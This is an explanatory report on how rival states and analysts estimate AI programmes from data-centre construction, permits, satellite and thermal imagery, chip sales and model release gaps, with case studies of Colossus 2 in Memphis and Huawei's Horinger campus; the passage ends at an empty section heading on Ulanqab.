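# What AI release dates, data centres and hiring reveal to rival states, and how far a major AI effort can be hidden

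## What an outside observer looks for in an AI programme

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. Only a few companies build such models, because the work takes tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, and the data centres that house them can draw as much power as a small city. A project that large is hard to hide completely. Builders clear land, utilities run power lines, chip makers report sales, engineers change employers, and the company usually ends up releasing a product that anyone can try. Other parts stay private, such as what the newest model can do and what its owner plans to do with it. Rival companies and governments infer these from what they can see.

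Outside observers study a rival's AI programme mainly to avoid strategic surprise, which is the failure to expect a development in time to respond to it. They collect indicators, which are observable facts that change the odds that a hypothesis about the programme is true, such as a freshly cleared field beside a high-voltage line or a burst of job advertisements for chip engineers. An indicator's value depends largely on how often it also appears where there is no such programme.

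### From chip order to release

A developer that wants more computing capacity needs chips and somewhere to put them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the number of fabrication plants necessary for AI chips at fewer than 20, so large purchases involve few suppliers. *Methodology*, a guide to tracking data centres by the non-profit research institute Epoch AI, assumes that a chip is first used about three months after it is sold. An outsider who learned of an order placed well before delivery would have more notice.

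Construction usually gives longer warning. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), a trade-press account of the institute's figures, gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years from construction to operation. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives under two years for the largest sites, starting from empty land. Low-resolution satellite images are available roughly every three days, unless cloud blocks the view, and are good enough to date when land is cleared and when a roof appears. Epoch AI assumes by default that a site first operates 150 days after the roof appears, which allows time to fit out the interior and install the racks. It allows more time if cooling or power equipment is still missing.

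A data centre's power connection leaves traces on the ground and in local government files. In the United States, a developer normally needs an air-quality permit for the centre's diesel backup generators, and the application may name the owner and the number of buildings planned, sometimes before there is anything to photograph. On the ground, an observer can recognise an AI data centre by its signature, the combination of cooling plant outside the walls, a row of generators and a substation.

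The next stage is training, the long computation that turns data into a model, and outsiders can see little of it. A working data centre gives off heat and draws current, but neither shows which model is being trained, or whether the chips are training anything rather than answering customers' queries. Scher and Thiergart think it would be hard to tell what chips are doing from non-invasive measures such as power consumption, at least if a state wants to mislead observers. An observer trying to predict the next model can therefore date the data centre fairly well, but does not know how long afterwards the model will follow.

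Companies usually use a finished model in-house before they release it. In-house use, before or without public release, is called internal deployment, and the time between a model's first use inside a company and its availability to outsiders is the release gap. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, puts this gap at weeks or months. Its example is Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced capabilities for cyber attack, which was available inside the company for at least six weeks before Anthropic announced it. According to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), OpenAI reported six months of safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4. Satellites can detect almost no sign of a model during the release gap, but staff know about it, and so do any outside testers.

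Outsiders can test a released model, but it may not be the developer's best. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a company can keep a model internal for the model's entire life. Of the 20 participants in *AI Researchers' Views* who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected public deployment. One participant thought that companies would hold back the large base model and sell cheaper ones distilled from it, meaning smaller models trained to imitate the large one. Twenty answers are too few to support a confident forecast, but if that participant is right, a released model shows only the minimum its maker can do.

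An observer can't reliably predict a release date from these intervals, because a company can train its next model in data centres it already has. In that case, a new building site helps the observer estimate only when extra capacity will arrive.

### Measuring power and computing capacity

Observers often describe the size of a site by its electrical power, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). A figure such as "100 MW" may refer to IT power, which is what the computing equipment consumes, or to total facility power, which also includes cooling, lighting and losses. Confusing the two leads to large errors. Epoch AI assumes that total facility power at peak is 1.2 times IT power for the big cloud companies and 1.4 times for others, unless it has better evidence.

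Computing capacity is measured in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. A site's total is its number of chips multiplied by the peak number of operations each can perform per second on 8-bit numbers, divided by the H100's figure of about 2 quadrillion. This total is the site's maximum capacity, not how much of it is in use.

Converting between megawatts and chip counts is easy with H100s. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 of them need about 130 MW and 5,000 need about 6 MW, which is similar to the demand of some 5,500 American homes. The conversion is less reliable with newer chips, which provide more computing per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Nebraska site has 237 MW of IT power and about 199,000 H100-equivalents, and projects 395 MW and 904,000 for the third quarter of 2028. Power would rise by two thirds while capacity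 rose four and a half times. An observer who measured the power correctly but guessed the wrong generation of chip could misjudge the computing capacity by a factor of more than two.

### Four questions about a programme

An outside observer wants to know whether an AI programme exists, how large it is, what its models can do and what its owner intends. Observers often confuse these questions, but evidence that answers one may be nearly useless for another.

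A covert project is an AI development effort whose existence or scale its owner hides from rival governments. An observer's main problem is establishing that such a project exists, which is hardly in doubt when a company advertises its data centres. A large building with a substation is weak evidence because, according to Scher and Thiergart, satellite information is unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres and may not easily distinguish them from other industrial buildings.

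Physical evidence is best at showing size, but the size of a building doesn't establish the size of a developer's programme, because developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent capacity from cloud companies. Epoch AI notes that the arrangement for any given site is often secret. Even at Omaha, where Google owns the chips, Epoch AI names Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as speculative.

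An AI programme's size is only a rough guide to its capability. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that training methods become about three times as efficient each year, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later. Two programmes with identical buildings can therefore differ greatly in capability if one has better methods, which satellite images can't show. To learn what an unreleased model can do, an outsider needs a source who has used it or a document written by someone who has.

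Intentions are even harder to determine, because the same chips can serve a chatbot, a drug-discovery project or a weapons laboratory, and their owner can change plans without moving any hardware. In some cases, the owner may not have decided what to use them for.

### Who is watching, and with what

Journalists, academics and research institutes rely on open-source intelligence, meaning material that is public or commercially available, such as satellite images, permits and company filings. Public listings of data centres vary in completeness and accuracy, according to FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, and satellite images are an independent check on them. Rival companies can use the same material, as well as what they hear from suppliers, customers and job applicants.

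States have all of this and more. ODNI's *What is Intelligence?*, an official American primer, lists six disciplines: signals intelligence (intercepted communications and electronic emissions), imagery, measurement and signature intelligence (physical attributes of a target, analysed with technical sensors), human sources, open sources, and geospatial intelligence, which combines imagery with other information about places. Overt collectors such as military attachés do most human intelligence collection. A state's own satellites, sensors and interception systems are called national technical means when it uses them without the other side's cooperation.

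Scher and Thiergart examined what each of these sources might reveal about hidden AI work. The last column below is an inference from their descriptions.

| Source | What it may pick up | Questions it can help with |
|---|---|---|
| Visual satellite images | Construction of data centres, chip plants and power supply | Existence, size |
| Infrared satellite images | A building that keeps a narrow temperature range all day | Existence, and whether the site is running |
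| Geophysical sensing | Underground construction | Existence |
| Power-grid analysis | Large loads and off-grid generation | Existence, size |
| Financial intelligence | Purchases of chips, components and raw materials | Existence, size |
| Tracking of specialists | Scarce experts at work on an undeclared project | Existence |
| Human sources | Leaks, whistleblowing, espionage, interviews | All four |
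| Interception and cyber operations | Activity at developers, data centres and chip producers | All four |

They rate several of these as feasible within a year, but they assume strong political will throughout and report low confidence in most of their ratings. The table is more useful as a list of places to look than as a measure of what a search would find. It also shows how heavily observers depend on human sources and intercepted messages to learn about capabilities and plans rather than buildings.

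### Indicators, signals and concealment

A signal is something shown on purpose to change what a rival believes, while an indicator may be unintentional. The distinction owes much to the political scientist Robert Jervis. Snyder's *Robert Jervis* describes how he separated signals, which an actor can send easily, from indices of behaviour, which are too difficult to fake or too much a part of what the actor is. A company's new campus is an indicator even when the company also uses it as a signal by inviting photographers.

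Company statements and satellite images can also conflict. A ten-building, 1.4 GW campus for Oracle and OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, was due in the second half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40 percent of AI data center* reports that images from early April 2026 showed six cleared plots, only one of them with signs of development. The analytics firm SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year but that 2027 was more realistic. The companies involved denied the reported delays. The images deserve more weight on the state of the site in April, because bare ground is hard to fake and a denial is easy to issue. The finishing date is a forecast, though, and the companies know things about their crews and deliveries that satellite images don't show.

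An owner who does not want a programme understood can use denial, which keeps true information from an observer, or deception, which leads the observer to a false belief through what is hidden and what is shown. *Strategic Denial and Deception* (Godson and Wirtz, 2000) treats the two as intertwined in practice, because a cover story works only while the truth stays hidden. Deception does not require a lie, and the definition in *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline* (Bruce, 2020) covers "true but tailored information". Bruce also describes how the Soviet Union created a false signature by disguising underground wartime command posts near Moscow as research facilities. American analysts exposed them only by comparing ten years of images for changes and anomalies.

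### How much an indicator should change an observer's mind

Intelligence analysts have a formal rule for this. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, describes experiments with it at the CIA, where he was an analyst. The rule is

R = P × L

where P is the prior odds (the odds on a hypothesis before the new evidence), L is the likelihood ratio, and R is the revised odds. To find L, the analyst asks how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, then how probable it would be if the hypothesis were false, and divides the one by the other. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and changes nothing, however striking it looks.

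The numbers in this example are invented. An observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a large building is an AI data centre, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. A new image shows rows of big cooling units, which appear at 90% of AI data centres and 5% of other large buildings. The likelihood ratio is 90/5, or 18, so the revised odds are 18 to 9, or 2 to 1, which is a probability of about 67%. If the observer had started from 1%, as one might for a building picked at random, the same image would have raised the probability only to about 15%.

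Denial makes images less informative, especially those that show no cooling units. In the example so far, such an image would have cut the probability from 10% to about 1%, which is close to an all-clear. If owners of covert sites conceal the equipment so well that only 20% of those sites show it, a sighting raises the probability to 31% instead of 67%. An image without cooling units then lowers it only from 10% to about 9%, so finding nothing is no longer reassuring.

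Zlotnick acknowledged difficulties with the method, and each has a counterpart here. One is that items of evidence may not be independent. Suppose the observer next spots a row of backup generators, and that generators are also 18 times as common at AI sites as at other large buildings. Multiplying again gives odds of 36 to 1, or a probability of 97%. But the cooling units had already made a warehouse very unlikely, and the main remaining alternative is an ordinary data centre, which also has generators. The true ratio for the generators is then close to 1, and the probability should stay near 67%.

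Evidence also goes out of date. A permit records a plan on the day of filing, and the owner may since have enlarged or stopped the project. Some evidence also affects the thing it is supposed to reveal. President Kennedy's public warnings in 1962 about missiles in Cuba were meant to dissuade Moscow from sending them, so it would have been a mistake to read them simply as a sign that missiles were coming. A government's warning about a rival's AI project is hard to interpret for the same reason.

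Zlotnick thought false evidence was perhaps the hardest problem. Analysts have to judge whether a report is accurate as well as what it would mean if it were, and they tend to judge accuracy by what they already believe. He suggests that refugees who claimed to have seen missiles near Havana were disbelieved partly because shipping missiles to Cuba seemed too foolish a move for Moscow.

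## What satellite images and permits show about American data centres

Real trackers also count cooling units, as in that invented example. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and a modern AI data centre produces so much heat that its cooling equipment usually stands on the roof or beside the walls, where satellites can photograph it. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, explained in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that his team often has little direct information about a site's power, so it estimates power from the cooling equipment and then uses that estimate to work out computing capacity and cost.

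### How Epoch AI measures a site

The search for a data centre usually begins with a lead, such as a company announcement, a news report or an entry in an older database. The *New York Times*, for example, alerted Epoch AI to Amazon data centres in Mississippi. Epoch's researchers knew only the county, so they searched images of it and found a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings because they matched an Amazon data centre in Indiana. The team also came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in New Albany, Ohio.

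Once they have the exact location, researchers look for images sharp enough to show the individual fans on a cooling unit, which takes a resolution of about 30 centimetres per pixel. They identify the type of equipment, then count the units and fans. Epoch AI has fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It predicts a unit's capacity from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. The next step is a short calculation:

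IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead exists because power supplies and lighting also give off heat, so the cooling plant has to remove somewhat more heat than the computing equipment produces. Multiplying IT power by the 1.2 or 1.4 mentioned earlier gives total facility power.

A permit document for Google's Omaha site provides a check on the method. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model estimated their combined capacity at 210.5 MW. The permit gives the towers' nominal flow as 144,480 gallons of water per minute, which converts to about 212 MW at the standard industry rates of 3 gallons per minute per cooling-tower ton and 4,396 watts per ton.

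To get from power to chips, Epoch AI divides again:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (rated power of one chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

Server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking inside an AI server. IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers the computing equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch AI then converts the chip count to H100-equivalents as already described. The calculation depends on which chip the data centre uses. If nobody has disclosed it, Epoch AI infers it from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. For instance, it assumes that a Microsoft data centre running by the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia B200s.

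Construction dates come mostly from the free, low-resolution images taken by the European Sentinel-2 satellites. New images and filings arrive irregularly, so Epoch AI dates each milestone to the earliest point when it expects the site to have reached it. The true date may be somewhat later.

Permits also show the owner's plans. An air-quality permit usually gives the number and size of the backup generators, and their total capacity often matches the site's peak power. At the largest AI data centres, however, backup capacity is increasingly far below peak power, so estimates based on the permit alone would be too low.

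### A worked example: Colossus 2

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, built Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, starting from an existing warehouse. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* covers the site from when land was first cleared.

| Date | What observers could see | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2025 | Land clearing beside the existing building | none | none |
| 8 September 2025 | 121 air-cooled chillers; gas turbines in Mississippi not fully connected | no estimate | no estimate |
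| 19 October 2025 | Turbines apparently connected, battery plant apparently complete | 239 MW | 278,000 |
| 13 January 2026 | First array of large dry coolers almost complete | 239 MW | 278,000 |
| 6 April 2026 | First array running, second about half built | 490 MW | 556,000 |
| 15 June 2026 | Cooling for about 850 MW; roof of third building half complete | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |
| 25 February 2027 (projected) | Third building complete | 1,531 MW | 1,824,000 |

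Epoch AI calculated that the 121 chillers could support 200 MW, or about 1.65 MW each. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on chips and data centres, had counted 119 on 22 August and also estimated roughly 200 MW. The two counts came from different images and differ by only two chillers, so the counting itself seems reliable.

The October figures, though, come mainly from SpaceX's S-1, the prospectus a company files with American regulators before it sells shares to the public. The S-1 lists the first cluster as having about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 MW of "compute power", which Epoch AI takes to mean the power of the AI servers. Multiplying that by the IT overhead of 1.14 gives 239 MW, and dividing 278,000 H100-equivalents by the number of processors gives about 2.5 per processor.

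Without the filing, an observer could have estimated the building's computing capacity from its power. The figures above imply about 2.2 kilowatts of IT power per processor, so 200 MW would run about 92,000 processors, equivalent to some 232,000 H100s. That is 17% below Epoch AI's October figure, and part of the gap may be equipment that arrived after the September image. An observer who wrongly assumed that the building held H100s, at about 1.3 kilowatts each, would have estimated only about 154,000. Misidentifying the chip would have caused a larger error than any likely miscount of the chillers.

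By June 2026 the prospectus implied at least 830 MW of server power, or 946 MW with the 14% addition. Epoch AI calculated about 850 MW from the cooling equipment and about 900 MW from the power equipment. Both figures are slightly lower, but close enough to confirm that xAI had carried out an expansion the prospectus described as its next phase. The projection for 2027 is less certain because it assumes that mobile coolers will make up a shortfall in cooling. Even with three cooling arrays that Epoch AI expects from the building plans, the site would have cooling for only about 1,390 MW, which is less than the projected total.

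The power supply was harder to see. SemiAnalysis found no substation or turbines in its August image. In July, xAI had bought a former Duke Energy power plant six miles away, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reports that state regulators let the company run gas turbines there for a year without a permit, and that it installed seven, totalling around 245 MW. Epoch AI thinks xAI may have chosen Mississippi for faster approval. Anyone who waited for a permit, or looked for turbines only beside the data centre, would have missed the main source of power.

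Information about suppliers can fill such a gap. Cleanview, which tracks energy and data-centre projects, reports that the rental company Solaris Energy Infrastructure has committed about 1,140 MW of turbines to xAI, 67% of Solaris's order book. It also lists permitted turbines from another supplier that xAI has not yet installed, so in that case the permit gives advance notice of growth.

Images also let outsiders check Musk's claim in January 2026 that Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt. According to 3DTested, Epoch AI replied that the site had only about 350 MW of cooling, too little to run 550,000 processors at full power even in winter. Epoch AI expected the site to reach a gigawatt by May.

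Epoch AI's own forecasts slipped too. In November 2025, when xAI was projecting a twelve-month build, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that Colossus 2 would pass a gigawatt of total facility power in February 2026. The later record puts the crossing between 6 April and 15 June, so the first forecast was between one and four and a half months early, while the revised one was about right.

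### How large the errors are, and how much of the world is covered

Even with product specifications, the true capacity of a cooling unit can be double or half what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large. Its estimates were almost exact in the two cases where it obtained the actual cooling capacity, and where it had some other figure to compare, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. These comparisons somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same figures. A better guide is Epoch AI's estimate that any given IT power figure has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For a site estimated at 500 MW, that means roughly 360 to 700 MW.

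Mistaking one kind of cooling for another can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI first took the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and estimated its power at 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The cooling model does not apply to Amazon's standard data centres, which have no obvious fans outside, although a single one can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

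Combining several kinds of evidence reduces the error in these estimates. At Stargate Abilene, a Texas campus that Oracle and OpenAI use, Epoch AI had six sources for the power of each building. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. But the sources are not always independent. Epoch AI's figures for the chips xAI owns come from its analysis of xAI's data centres, so it can't use them to check that analysis.

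When Epoch AI launched the database in November 2025, it covered 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI put this at roughly 15% of the 15 million or so that chip makers had delivered worldwide. The other 85% wasn't necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI had started with the largest sites in one country.

Epoch AI has since expanded the database to 96 sites with a combined 15.1 GW of IT power. It estimated that these sites held 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity as of 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Many of the missing sites are probably ordinary ones of under 100 MW, which attract less news coverage and have a smaller footprint.

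Most entries in the database started with information that a company, journalist or official had made public, so these figures do not measure how well satellites find data centres whose owners want them hidden.

### Checking announcements against the ground

*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), tests what ordinary daylight images can add to company statements. Its author, a trained imagery analyst who had contributed to Epoch AI's database, examined a 100 MW data centre that the developer Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and Colossus 1, xAI's older site in Memphis.

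The study compared Khazna's announcements about Ajman with dated satellite images. The company said on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before showed disturbed earth and a marked perimeter. On 21 April 2025 it said the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the metal framing was only nearing completion in August. FAS acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna first promised operation by the third quarter of 2025, then moved the end of the initial phase to December 2026.

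The study reports that xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus 1, but aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and an image from October showed 12. A new substation at the site looked about the same size as one that the local utility had rated at 150 MW, so the study estimated a similar capacity. The utility's plans for a further 150 MW gave this estimate some support.

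The study covers only two sites, so it can't establish how often companies misreport progress. It is more useful for judging the method. Daylight images work well for following construction at a known address, because the changes are large and old images are cheap, but they work poorly for finding a data centre whose location is unknown or telling whether a finished one is in use.

SynMax, a company that sells satellite analysis to energy firms and investors, applied similar methods on a larger scale. The *Financial Times* reported its findings on 16 April 2026. PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines* reports that SynMax found almost 40% of American data-centre projects at risk of falling behind schedule. Tom's Hardware reported that major projects involving Microsoft, OpenAI and others were likely to miss their dates by more than three months.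 Besides the Shackelford County campus, it describes a 1.2 GW site for OpenAI in Milam County, Texas, where images showed only one building under construction. SB Energy, a partner in the project, said it was on schedule. Construction executives nevertheless spoke of shortages of electricians and pipe fitters.

SynMax dates the clearing of the land and the appearance of the first structure, then estimates a completion date from how long earlier projects took. SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* gives examples from late April 2026. One building was due on 30 June, but its first structure had appeared only in March, and SynMax's median estimate for its opening was April 2027. Another site with the same due date had no structures, and SynMax expected it in December 2027. SynMax also expected one building to open more than seven months ahead of its official date.

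It is unclear which projects the 40% covers. Tom's Hardware describes data-centre projects, while SynMax writes of "energy projects". Tom's Hardware also says that SynMax's images were compared with permits, company statements and interviews, but SynMax says that its own analysis uses no interviews or permits. Both accounts of the method could be true if the newspaper did the cross-checking.

The share of late projects depends heavily on which promises the analyst counts. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported an estimate by the data firm Sightline Climate that as many as half of the world's data centres due in 2026 could face delays, with up to 11 GW announced but showing no sign of construction. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, object that such counts include projects that nobody should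 have expected in 2026. For instance, one developer announced a 5 GW campus with 300 MW to open that year, but images show no physical progress. They add that the two largest cloud companies alone are building more than the 5 GW that Sightline found under construction in the whole United States.

The authors work for SemiAnalysis, which sells its own forecasts. Their evidence is that those forecasts for the end of 2026 had barely changed in six months, but a stable forecast can be wrong. Their point about what to count is still sound, and it also applies to SynMax's 40%. An observer interested in a rival's capacity can ignore the overall rate of delay and check whether the particular site has a roof and cooling.

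### What heat can show

A data centre can have a roof, chillers and a grid connection and still be idle. Thermal cameras can help show whether it is running, because working chips produce heat that the cooling equipment releases outdoors. Most published examples come from companies that sell thermal imaging.

SynMax's *Vulcan Weekly Research* describes a drone flight over Stargate Abilene in late 2025. All the outdoor heat exchangers at the first two buildings were warm, which SynMax called definitive evidence of live AI workloads on Nvidia GB200 chips. The images show only that something inside was producing heat, and the information about the chips came from the developer, Crusoe. The flight also did not show when the buildings had started up. SynMax gives two dates for that, two months apart, one from Crusoe and one from an industry database.

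A data centre in Vineland, New Jersey, built by DataOne for the cloud company Nebius, is a better test because observers disagreed about it. Knuhtsen and colleagues saw the first chillers installed and concluded that the developer had delivered 25 MW by about October 2025 and the building's full 50 MW by January or February 2026. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* reports that a drone found every rooftop cooling unit cold in March. The roof was still cold on 3 June, after SynMax's own median estimate for the opening had also passed. SynMax's *The Weekly Vulcan Report* reports that a drone did not find parts of the cooling plant warm until 25 June, when about 25 of the site's 62 generators were running.

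The two firms may have been measuring different things, since chillers are installed when a building is nearly ready for computers but warm up only when computers or other equipment are running. A light load in cold weather might also leave too little heat to notice, though that explains the March reading better than the June one. The thermal images are the stronger evidence of whether the site was in real use that spring. Thermal imaging can also help check permits. Floodlight's *One of East Coast's largest data centers accused of 'violating federal law'* describes thermal drone footage of generators running at Vineland that Floodlight says had no permits.

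Heat is especially useful at converted sites, where there is little new construction to see. At Helios, a former bitcoin mine that the company Galaxy had turned into a data centre, a flight on 31 July 2026 showed that the cooling was running, although an industry database listed a start date of 30 November. SynMax acknowledges that its satellite monitoring had less to detect there. Galaxy had already reported the opening in early July, so the flight only confirmed what the company had said.

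A warm roof is weak evidence of AI, because a thermal image alone would not distinguish an AI data centre from a bitcoin mine. SatVu (2025), a British company that sells thermal satellite images, used a picture of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, to advertise its ability to monitor data centres. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* puts the mine's consumption at 700 MW, as much as a very large AI data centre.

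Satellites could observe a rival's data centre without a drone having to fly over the site. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that the company's 3.5-metre-resolution images can detect a data centre starting up days or weeks before any announcement. It reports no test comparing predicted start dates with actual ones. It also promises monitoring at all hours and in any weather, which is doubtful because cloud blocks thermal infrared as well as visible light. FAS expects heat from cooling equipment and substations to be visible at this resolution, but leaves the question to future research.

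### Chips, users and purposes

An observer who knew a data centre's exact power capacity would still not know which chips it contains. In Epoch AI's list, Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana has 1,037 MW of IT power, about 10% more than Colossus 2, but its computing capacity of 818,000 H100-equivalents is about 26% lower. The difference comes from the hardware inside, which images of the finished buildings do not show. FAS notes that images of the foundations, taken before the roof covers them, may show how many rows of racks a building will hold. These images would still not show the model of chip.

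It is still hard to tell training from everyday use with thermal images, because SynMax itself says that chips give off heat in both cases. Epoch AI estimates that data centres draw 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance, so a reading somewhat below the maximum is normal and doesn't show what the chips are doing.

A data centre's user can change while the building stays the same. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* records that Anthropic, a competitor of xAI, signed an agreement in May 2026 to use all of that site's computing capacity. Outsiders learned from the agreement that chips from xAI's programme now served Anthropic's. If a tenant is undisclosed, images of the buildings don't show who it is.

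### How much warning a building site gives

Estimates of how long a data centre takes to build vary widely because they use different start and end points. Sightline Climate gives 12 to 18 months as typical, FAS cites 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, and Knuhtsen and colleagues say it can take more than four years from buying the land. Colossus 2 was much faster. Its first cluster was running less than eight months after land clearing began, and the site passed a million H100-equivalents within 16 months. Using an existing warehouse and generating power at a separate site saved time.

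An observer who waits for firmer evidence, such as installed cooling equipment, gets less notice before a data centre starts up. SemiAnalysis counted 119 chillers at Colossus 2 on 22 August 2025, and Epoch AI believes the first cluster was online by 19 October, less than two months later.

Satellite images and permits can reveal new computing capacity long before it could produce a new AI capability. Epoch AI estimated in November 2025 that, if trends held, the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Few sites will be that large, and analysts can identify the candidates from images years ahead. For example, Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin to be fully operational in September 2027 and the first phase of Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana to open in January 2028. Training a model, and the gap between training and release, would add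 to the delay.

An observer may also misjudge which company will use a data centre. Someone who had watched Colossus 2 since the land was cleared had good reason to expect much stronger models from xAI. But by June 2026, when the site reached a million H100-equivalents, Anthropic was using part of it.

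## What outsiders can establish about China's computing power

Epoch AI could check its Colossus 2 estimate against a prospectus and its Omaha estimate against a permit. Chinese permits, company filings and local reporting are less open, so outsiders depend more on the images and on assumptions about what the buildings contain. Those assumptions are harder to make because the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A Chinese data centre may therefore hold domestic chips, weaker American chips designed to comply with the rules, or smuggled ones.

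### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Huawei is China's biggest developer of AI chips, and its data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the country's largest. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates the site's capacity from satellite images, company documents and estimates of Huawei's chip sales.

The images show three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings, on land where villages used to stand. The zones differ in their rooftop cooling equipment. Of two North zone buildings pictured in the study, one has three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and the other has no cooling equipment that Cottier and Bye could make out. Two buildings in the South zone have many more cooling units. Modern AI servers tend to have more than ten times the industry's average power density and so need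 more cooling. The researchers therefore concluded that the North zone was unlikely to house powerful AI chips and left it out, although an estimate based only on floor space would have included it.

The remaining four buildings had enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch AI compared this with the capacity of the substation (304 MW) and the backup generators (230 MW). The three figures are close enough to give some confidence in the site's capacity, but they don't show how much equipment Huawei had installed.

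Small details indicated which buildings were running. One image appears to show water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, spinning fans have coloured "ghosts" because the satellite records different colours at slightly different moments. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* also mentions cars parked in front of one building. By August 2026, three of the four buildings seemed to be in use. For the fourth, a local government announced a "completion acceptance filing" in late September, and Epoch AI allowed three more months for the servers. Chinese officials publish some useful documents, although this one helped establish the date rather than the computing capacity.

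The chip estimate rests on weaker evidence. Cottier and Bye assumed that each building held the chips Huawei was selling about four months before the building opened. That gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 of the older 910B. The total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

Epoch AI's entry for the site lists only 170 MW of IT power, partly because it leaves out the fourth building. It also assumes that about 76% of the racks are in use, the reported rate for the whole Horinger New Area, the development zone around the campus. The three working buildings would hold about 107,000 H100-equivalents if Huawei had filled every rack. As a plausibility check, Cottier and Bye note that Horinger would have used about 11% of all the 910C chips sold by the end of March 2026. This shows that enough chips were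 available, but the check is not independent because the calculation already used the same sales estimates.

The comparison with the United States is more certain than the estimate itself. Colossus 2 has about 14 times Horinger's computing capacity, and even at the top of the interval Horinger would have only about 13% of Colossus 2's capacity. Cottier and Bye also searched China's main data-centre hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger: Huawei's campus at Wuhu and one that VNET is building at Ulanqab. Epoch AI projects that the VNET campus will reach 123,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 and 388,000 in late 2027 or early 2028. That forecast assumes that VNET will take about two years to finish each of its newer buildings, although its first five took roughly one year each.

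### How much the choice of chip matters

Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* describes a data centre in Hebei province with 169 MW of IT power, almost exactly as much as Horinger, but estimates its computing capacity at 32,000 H100-equivalents, 60% less than Horinger's. The whole difference comes from the assumption that Alibaba uses Nvidia's H20, a chip weakened to meet the export rules. With hardware like that in Colossus 2, the same power would support about 200,000 H100-equivalents, roughly six times as many.

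Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records a revision to the estimates for one Chinese campus. Projected computing capacity fell by almost a third, from 222,000 to 151,000 H100-equivalents, while projected power barely changed, from 457 to 453 MW. Epoch AI had listed about 100,000 Ascend 910C chips there and now lists a mixture of three Huawei chips and the H20.

Smuggling makes this even harder. Epoch AI can reasonably assume that Huawei fills its own data centres with Huawei chips, but an internet company might use any chips it can get and would have reason not to disclose banned ones.

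### Planned and delivered capacity at Ulanqab

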